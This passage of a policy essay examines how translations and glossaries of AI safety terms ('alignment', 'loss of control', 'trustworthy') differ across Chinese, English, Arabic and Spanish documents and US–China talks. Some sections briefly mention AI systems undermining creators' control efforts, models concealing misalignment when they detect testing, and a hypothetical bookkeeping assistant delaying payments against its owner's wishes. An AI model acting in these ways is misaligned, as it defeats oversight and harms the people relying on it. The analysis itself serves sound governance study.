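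The Arabic version has its own problem a sentence later. It describes research as gradually *inflaming* these discussions (احتدام), while the Chinese describes it as gradually advancing them.

### The scientists' joint statements

Chinese and Western scientists have also published joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang started in October 2023. The signatories speak for themselves and not for governments, so they mostly recommend what companies and states should do rather than make promises.

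IDAIS participants seem to draft the statements at the meetings. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that they drafted and signed the text over three days at the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the first day's discussions in Venice in 2024 became the basis of that meeting's statement. Neither account names a drafting language.

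At least the first statement seems more likely to have been drafted in English than in Chinese. The Chinese sentence that IDAIS displays from it follows the English clause by clause and runs for 56 characters without a comma, which few people writing directly in Chinese would do. The later excerpts read more naturally in Chinese. For example, the Venice text changes an abstract English subject, the global nature of AI risks, to "because the risks that AI brings are global, we must…".

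The first statement already used duìqí, in the same autumn as the earliest of the Chinese article titles that Wang and colleagues list. The Chinese text is in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

| English (2023) | Chinese | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI systems" | 前沿人工智能系统 | Frontier AI systems |
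| "demonstrably aligned" | 明确地……相对齐 | Clearly aligned |
| "their designer's intent" | 其设计者的意图 | Their designers' intentions |
| "appropriate norms and values" | 社会规范与价值观 | Social norms and outlook on values |
| A third of research and development spending "on AI safety" | 用于人工智能安全研究 | For AI safety research |

The most important change is the translation of "demonstrably" as 明确地, which means "clearly" or "explicitly". The English word requires developers to be able to show that a system is aligned, whereas a company could meet the Chinese standard by writing its aims down clearly. Elsewhere in the Chinese text, developers must prove to regulators that their most advanced models will not cross certain red lines, but a Chinese reader would not necessarily learn that they must prove alignment too.

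In the Chinese translation, "appropriate norms" became "social norms". The English leaves open who decides what is appropriate, while the Chinese suggests norms that a society already has. A Chinese regulator could easily list these, beginning with the core socialist values. It is unclear whether the translator intended this change or only wanted a phrase that sounded natural, since "appropriate norms" is vague in any language.

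The spending commitment is slightly narrower in Chinese. A developer that spent a third of its research and development budget on building chatbot filters could claim to have met the English version, but to meet the Chinese version it would have to argue that building filters is research. Apart from these points, the two texts contain much the same requests, including those for sufficient human control and a global network of institutions.

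The 2025 Shanghai statement uses 对齐 ("alignment") in its title, 确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制，以保障人类福祉 ("Ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems, to safeguard human well-being"). The title includes both alignment, which Chinese scientists tend to emphasize, and control, which Chinese officials tend to emphasize, and it specifies that humans should have the control.

The title does not specify what the systems should be aligned with, but the English summary calls for systems that "remain controllable and aligned with human intentions and values". The 2023 statement listed the designer's intent first. A system that served only its designer would satisfy that part of the 2023 statement, but it would be harder to defend under the later wording.

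The IDAIS website introduces the Shanghai statement differently in English and Chinese. For the three earlier dialogues, the site displays the same sentence in both languages. For Shanghai, the English excerpt is a warning that some current AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", while the Chinese text beside it is the statement's title, which expresses an aim. This difference comes from the choice of excerpt, not from translation, so it doesn't show that the statements themselves promise different things. Still, someone who read only the excerpts could conclude that the Western scientists were alarmed and the Chinese scientists were not, although both groups signed.

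The recommendations can be stated almost without the word "alignment". The signatories want developers to test advanced models thoroughly before and after release, the international community to set red lines that outsiders can verify, and researchers to build systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* summarizes the "Shanghai Consensus" as red lines and safe-by-design research.

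Chinese institutions are unlikely to be avoiding duìqí because they don't know it. Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the state think tank, signed the scientists' statement in Shanghai, where the dialogue ended on 25 July. The next day, CAICT's president led the presentation there of the Chinese industry commitments, which don't contain the word. The scientists also presented their statement to senior Chinese officials. CAICT seems to have chosen its vocabulary to suit companies and regulators, though the commitments may have kept the wording of their 2024 predecessor.

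Later statements in the series did not use "alignment" regularly. The Venice statement of 2024 warned of "loss of human control", according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024). The London declaration of 2026 is mainly about cyberattacks and biological misuse, and Tsinghua University again mentions loss of control among the challenges ahead. Because the topic had changed, the different wording is little evidence that the scientists had come to dislike the term.

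### Harmless, ambiguous and misleading

Sorting the differences by their likely effect on an official gives a different order from sorting them by how strange they look.

| Meaning in English | Translation | Back-translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 安全和安保 (Chinese, 2025) | Ānquán and guarding | Harmless |
| Global public good | 全球公共产品 (Venice) | Global public product | Harmless |
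| Coordinate | 合作 (Beijing dialogue, 2024) | Cooperate | Harmless |
| Enjoy the benefits safely | *disfrutar con seguridad* (Spanish, 2024) | Enjoy safely, or enjoy for certain | Ambiguous |
| AI agents | عملاء (Arabic, 2025, in places) | AI agents, or AI customers | Ambiguous |
| Appropriate norms | 社会规范 (Chinese, 2023) | Social norms | Ambiguous |
| General-purpose AI | 通用人工智能 (Chinese, 2024) | Usually AGI | Misleading out of context |
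| Lacks the ability to pose the risk | *la concepción … no plantea este riesgo* (Spanish, 2024) | The design does not pose this risk | Misleading |
| Not yet settled science | 尚未成为科学内容 (Chinese, 2025) | Has not yet become scientific content | Misleading |
| Non-consensual intimate images | الصور الحميمة غير المقبولة (Arabic, 2025) | Unacceptable intimate images | Misleading |

安保 (ānbǎo) normally refers to guarding people and buildings, but using it next to ānquán makes clear that the experts mean two things. Chinese economists use "public product" for a public good, something everyone can benefit from. The Chinese term is arguably clearer than the English "public good", which can also mean the common welfare.

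The Arabic summary contains the strangest mistranslations. In a passage on agents, attackers might "kidnap" what readers could take to be the company's customers. The list of experts places the EU's representative at Amnesty International's European office instead of the European AI Office, presumably because someone or some program expanded "AI" wrongly. Both errors are embarrassing, but hardly anyone would make a worse decision because of them.

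The phrase about "scientific content" looks milder but could do more harm. The 2024 Chinese summary correctly said that research on general-purpose AI had not yet reached firm scientific conclusions. The 2025 version makes it sound as if much of the research isn't science, which gives officials a reason to ignore the whole report. The 2025 version also corrected the translation of "general-purpose AI", so the translators may have started afresh instead of revising the older text.

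The most serious mistake is in the Arabic summary of 2025 and does not involve the term "alignment". The Chinese summary of 2025 lists AI-generated child sexual abuse material among the ways criminals already use AI. At the same point, the Arabic has only "sexual pornographic material" made by AI, without mentioning children, and it describes fake pornography as "unacceptable" where the Chinese has "without consent". The Arabic does mention child abuse material in its main findings a few pages earlier, but an official who drafted a ban from the detailed list alone would leave out both children and consent.

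## How far differences of wording affect talks on AI risk

Differences of wording might matter less in talks than in translated documents. Negotiators can ask each other what a word means, and they usually have interpreters and experts with them, whereas an official who misreads a translated summary may never find out. But wording might also matter more in talks, because governments are held to what they sign.

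Some people think different words make negotiators misunderstand each other. Others think the words merely reflect different interests, or that vague words are useful because they let governments sign agreements without settling their disputes.

### Misunderstanding, interests and useful vagueness

Participants in unofficial US–China talks on AI and national security found early on that the lack of shared definitions limited how precisely they could understand each other, according to Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who has led the American team. He was speaking at the panel discussion transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have brought experts together for these talks since October 2019.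 *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, makes a similar point about policymakers in general, who may struggle to see what AI threatens if people can't agree how to define and distinguish the dangers.

The biggest risk of misunderstanding probably comes from words that both sides think they know. Negotiators will ask about an unfamiliar term, but few would ask what a common word like "control" means.

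The words may instead follow from what each side wants. Dong Ting (2025), a fellow at CISS, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that countries and companies now compete to define AI risk. Dong thinks they can do so because nobody can prove which AI risk is the greatest, whereas the blast of a nuclear weapon can be measured. In Dong's account, people therefore start with a story about risk that suits them and then look for a technical threat that fits it.

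| Who | Preferred terms | What they gain, according to Dong |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Existential risks" from "frontier models" | American companies become essential partners in controlling the danger |
| Europe | "Ethics", "trustworthy AI" | Europe can extend its expertise in regulating data |
| China | AI safety as "a global public good" | A few countries can't monopolize the rules |
| OpenAI | "Alignment with human goals" | Attention goes to the company's research strengths |
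| Anthropic | "Constitutional AI" (training a model on written principles) | Attention goes to areas where it claims special expertise |

Dong thinks a single global framework is "neither achievable nor necessary" and that countries should try different models of governance and learn from one another. Dong doesn't conclude that the risks are imaginary or that talks are pointless.

The matches in the table are plausible, but such matches are too easy to find after the fact. If China had been the country warning most loudly about existential risk, someone could have explained this by saying that it wanted to slow down American laboratories. The American framing has also changed. Dong's colleague Xiao Qian writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that the language of "winning the AI race" now dominates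 many policy discussions in Washington. And most of the researchers who first spoke of alignment in the 2010s had no product to sell.

Governments' interests do seem to explain why they hold talks on AI risk at all. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The two governments held an AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations that also covered tariffs (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

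Diplomats call the deliberate use of vague words "constructive ambiguity". Stamboliev and Christiaens criticize "trustworthy AI" for being open to different interpretations, and LaCroix and colleagues criticize "alignment" for the same reason. But a term that can keep people with different views in a coalition is also useful to diplomats trying to get an agreement signed.

Throughout the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), the two sides commit themselves to trustworthy AI, but they also admit that they may disagree about who should assess risks, who should be legally responsible and how much should be voluntary. The US would probably not have agreed to the term "trustworthy" if it had meant "subject to binding law".

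The best-known case of constructive ambiguity is UN Security Council Resolution 242, which the Council adopted unanimously in 1967. The English text calls on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Without "the" before "territories", it leaves open whether this means all of them. The French *des territoires occupés* reads more like "from the occupied territories", meaning all of them. The vagueness helped the Council agree, but governments have argued about the sentence ever since.

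### The EU–US list of terms

The 2022 EU-U.S. roadmap called for shared terminology, and six experts from the two sides began by defining 65 terms. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* describes how they revised the list for a second edition, published in April 2024. One of the six, Gry Hasselbalch, had also sat on the EU expert group that settled on the word "trustworthy".

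The experts invited comments for four weeks in late 2023 and received 34 contributions. They gave special attention to proposals that cited authoritative sources. They then amended 24 terms and added 13.

Nobody commented on another 24 of the original terms, which the experts took as evidence of "an emerging consensus". This is weak evidence, because there were only 34 contributions on 65 terms, and people may have written only about the ones they cared about.

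The experts also set aside comments on "pending" terms, for which no law or institution had yet fixed a definition. This kept the list authoritative but postponed the terms that Europeans and Americans might have needed most help with. The new entries for "deep fake" and "training data" rely on the EU's AI Act, and the one for "AI system" relies on the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. At least in these cases, the list records agreements that others had already reached.

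Alignment is not among the 37 terms that the second edition added or amended. The nearest entry is "human values for AI", which explains that designers have to negotiate between different values, be aware of the economic interests behind AI systems and respect cultural diversity. It doesn't specify which values the AI should have or how to check that it has them.

The entry for "trustworthy AI" begins with the European definition (lawful, ethical and robust) and then adds the American list of characteristics from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither side had to give anything up, and officials from each can find their own wording in the entry. A shared definition could therefore still contain the differences that CSET found between countries' definitions.

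An industry representative quoted in Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* hoped that the cooperation could lead to one set of standards. But half of the definition comes from an American framework that is voluntary, while the EU's AI Act is binding, so a company can't tell from the shared entry whether it has to do what the entry describes.

### The US–China glossaries

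The Brookings and Tsinghua teams originally wanted a joint glossary. By September 2023 they had 25 overlapping entries and planned to publish them together, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). Five months later they discussed the first six terms in Munich, including autonomous weapons and human–machine interaction. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared their governments' published definitions rather than seek a shared one, which would have been the "lowest common denominator".

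In August 2024, Brookings published its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS published a parallel glossary, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). At a meeting in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Tsinghua CISS's later *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) deals only with loss of control.

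| Term | American glossary | Chinese glossaries |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People can't direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it is misaligned or deceptive | The system doesn't work towards the goals people intended, or people can't effectively oversee it and intervene |
| Controllability | Being able to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output | People can direct, suspend or stop the system, and a human is finally responsible |
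| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to act lawfully and have a tested weapon | A human confirms critical steps, such as the target and the strike |
| Transparency | People can get information about a system | People can understand how a system works, but without harm to national interests |

Neither side's glossary has an entry for alignment. The Americans mention misalignment as a possible cause of losing control, and say that trustworthy systems are built to "align with core values in society". The Chinese part on loss of control quotes a passage from the 2025 AI Safety Governance Framework that uses 价值对齐, the shorter Chinese term for value alignment. It also describes an AI agent's objective using the word 失配 (shīpèi), literally "mismatch", which the English version translates as "misalignment". A search of the Chinese text for 对齐 (duìqí) would miss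 this second passage.

Some military terms were difficult because Chinese has only near equivalents. For "chain of command", the Chinese experts give "command relationship". For "decision point", they give "decision-making", which describes a commander reaching a decision, while the American definition refers to a point in space and time when the commander expects to decide. An American who asked at which decision point a human steps in might therefore be told how the human steps in rather than when.

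"Meaningful human control" was an academic term in both China and the United States, so it doesn't seem to be another translation problem. The Chinese experts write that it isn't an official military term and comes from scholars' papers. The American definition also comes from scholars, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who published it in 2015. The Pentagon's directive instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

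The differing definitions of "loss of control" are the wording difference most likely to cause trouble in an agreement. Suppose a company's AI bookkeeping assistant starts delaying payments to make the cash balance look better, although the company's owner wanted the bills paid on time. The owner notices and can switch it off at any moment. This counts as loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the system isn't working towards the intended goals, but not under the American one. If the two countries promised to report every loss-of-control incident, China could reasonably expect reports that the United States saw no reason to send.

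The American definition of loss of control treats misalignment as a possible cause, while the Chinese definition counts something very similar to misalignment as loss of control in itself. Li Qiang, the law professor who wrote the Chinese part, found no established definition in the Chinese literature and had to build one from dictionaries and policy documents.

English usage isn't much clearer. Müller and Snell (2026) complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length don't first establish what control is. The American glossary defines an existential risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or make at least half of global infrastructure or of the livable environment unusable, while many English-speaking researchers reserve the term for extinction or something close to it. Two Americans discussing existential risk in English could therefore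 misunderstand each other.

The entries on autonomous weapons fit Dong's argument better. The Americans define an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Chinese glossary repeats China's 2022 submission to the UN, which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without any human control throughout its mission, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways humans can't predict.

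A missile that picks its own targets is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, even if an operator can call it off. It does not count as "unacceptable" under the Chinese definition, because someone can stop it. A ban on "unacceptable" weapons might therefore cover very few. The Chinese experts' position does not come from a mistranslation, and the UN paper they quote openly argues that general bans could weaken countries' legitimate defence. Both sides understand each other well once they have read the definitions, but they still disagree.

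### The Singapore Consensus

In May 2026, more than 100 participants from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Contributors came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and from the EU's AI Office and CAICT, a Chinese state think tank. Casper and Mindermann (2026) were among the lead writers of the resulting document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

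The subtitle of "The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities" refers to a "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem". This wording is close to the 安全可靠可控 ("safe/secure, reliable, controllable") of China's 2019 principles, but has "trustworthy", the term favoured in Europe, in place of "controllable". One section of the first chapter is about assessing the risk of losing control, and the third of the four main chapters is called "Control", though the subtitle could lead a reader to expect a document about product quality.

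No chapter or section title contains the word "alignment". It appears in a table of definitions, where it means creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", with a note that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. By that definition, most alignment research belongs in the second chapter, on development, which covers specifying what a system should do, building it and verifying the result. Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary.

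Alignment is more prominent in the executive summary, where better "alignment/control methods" for AI that resists oversight are part of one of the three research priorities described as critical. The drafters also want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested and might conceal its misalignment.

This is mild evidence that soft wording can help. The subtitle doesn't put off ministers who dislike talk of AI escaping human control, and researchers still find that risk covered in the chapters. The chapters are specific, so the subtitle doesn't hide a dispute. But agreement was also easy to reach, because the contributors spoke for themselves and committed no company or government to anything.

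Casper and Mindermann explain cooperation mainly by the parties' interests. Boeing and Airbus compete but share safety information, because it gives neither much of an advantage and a crash is bad for both. Some AI safety research is similar, and rivals can share it without first agreeing on whose values an AI should follow.

### Has a word ever derailed the talks?

No participant or interpreter seems to have published a first-hand account of a specific misunderstanding that an AI term caused in international talks. Kahl said that missing definitions limited understanding but gave no example, and neither did the other speakers on the 2025 panel, several of whom had worked on the dialogue for years.

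This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The talks were private, interpreters normally keep what they hear confidential, and two people who misunderstand each other may both leave satisfied. The participants were also unusually well prepared. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, later sat on the Singapore steering committee, and people who meet this often presumably learn what the others mean, so new officials might misunderstand each other more.

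The panel discussed a disagreement about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could have been about the term itself. The moderator, Ryan Hass, had the impression that Chinese participants were more sceptical that AGI would arrive soon, or at all. The Chinese term for AGI has caused confusion in translated reports, but nobody on the panel gave it as the reason. Dong suggested that in Chinese thought, intelligence is an endless process of learning from experience, while Western philosophy also allows for knowledge that goes beyond experience. Dong also attributed the scepticism to Chinese start-ups having to make money sooner and so concentrating on practical products.

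The philosophical explanation is not very convincing. Xiao Qian told the same panel that Chinese scientists argue fiercely about AGI among themselves, and Lu Chuanying, another Chinese participant, has since pointed out that the Western researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagree about whether large models can lead to AGI. This looks like an ordinary dispute about the future, which a better translation of "AGI" wouldn't settle.

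Participants mostly cited politics when explaining what had slowed them down. Xiao said that new sanctions had made the dialogue harder. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same centre, listed the secrecy around nuclear weapons, the difficulty of verifying promises and a lack of trust as obstacles.

The Paris AI summit of February 2025 shows that a shared language may do little to produce agreement. About 60 countries, including China, signed its declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not, even though the text was available in English. Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said that the declaration lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security.

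The two countries that needed no translation refused to sign the declaration, while a country whose officials use one word for both safety and security signed it. The British objection also counts against recommending vague wording, because vagueness seems to have lost the declaration a signature.

Paris is only one case, and refusals are easier to see than misunderstandings, so counting only what gets reported would exaggerate the role of interests. Still, there is quite strong evidence that disputes can continue even after a term is clearly defined, whereas most examples of damage from a misunderstood term are hypothetical.

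### Glossaries

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps to fund the US–China dialogue, told the panel that this agreement came from the publication of the dialogue's common glossary. The dates don't support that very well, because Brookings reported in April 2024 that the dialogue's experts already agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, four months before they published any glossary.

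Glossaries also take a long time to write. Xiao said that the five recognized nuclear powers took ten years of difficult discussions to produce the joint glossary of nuclear terms they published in 2022. Ten years ago, hardly anyone outside a few research groups talked about AI alignment. The American half of the AI glossary gained nine terms in March 2025 and only one more by January 2026.

Parallel definitions are probably better than joint ones for this purpose. A joint entry for autonomous weapons would have taken longer and might have been too vague to show that China would allow weapons that others want to ban. Dong, who worked on the Chinese half and thinks that risk definitions serve interests, told the panel that the aim was partly to understand why the two sides define things differently.

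### Printing the original term

Printing the original term next to its translation takes almost no effort. The 2024 Chinese glossary says in English that trustworthy AI must ensure "social security", which an American might take to mean pensions. The phrase almost certainly comes from China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, whose Chinese text uses 社会安全, meaning the safety or security of society. If the glossary had included those four characters in brackets, any interpreter could have cleared up any confusion in seconds.

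The later Chinese part on loss of control prints the whole text in both languages, which helps in the same way. Its English version warns of what could happen "without insufficient management" of an AI's knowledge about weapons. Taken literally, this means that the danger comes from sufficient management. The Chinese text beside it reads 如不能有效管控, "if it cannot be effectively controlled".

Printing the original term beside its translation doesn't help when the original is ambiguous. An English reader who sees 失控 beside "loss of control" still won't know whether the term covers an AI bookkeeping assistant that its owner can switch off.

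### Describing the failure

Negotiators can also avoid the disputed word and describe what they fear. "An AI system keeps making payments after its owner has ordered it to stop" is easy to translate into almost any language, and people can understand it without a theory of alignment. Similarly, the Biden–Xi agreement concerned who decides to use nuclear weapons and didn't depend on the phrase "meaningful human control".

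Before the early meetings of the US–China dialogue, each side wrote memos on how it understood various topics. Meserole thinks the most useful ones described how AI fails. The memos made it harder for either side to defend the assumption that the other didn't know about the dangers and would rush ahead, a belief that could have given it a reason to cut corners too.

The participants later worked through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of them around accidents that could have happened to either country, so that nobody had to defend their own side. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. Schneider found that the scenarios each side proposed also showed what it feared most, which definitions rarely do.

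Descriptions have drawbacks too. They are long, and a list of failures will omit any that nobody has foreseen. Precise wording can also deter governments from signing. A government that would readily endorse "safe and trustworthy AI" may refuse to promise that it will report every system that ignores an order to stop.

Clear wording can't make anyone keep a promise, so a way to verify compliance would do more for trust than a better translation of "trustworthy". Lu told the panel that countries had spent a long time agreeing on responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but ended up accusing each other because compliance was hard to verify. Casper and Mindermann recommend research on hardware that could prove a company or state is honouring its commitments without revealing its secrets.

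Clear descriptions may be most useful in an emergency. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Xiao worries that a government could mistake another country's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A message that read only "we have lost control of a system" would mean different things under the two glossaries. It would be safer to say what the system is doing, whether anyone can stop it and that nobody ordered it.
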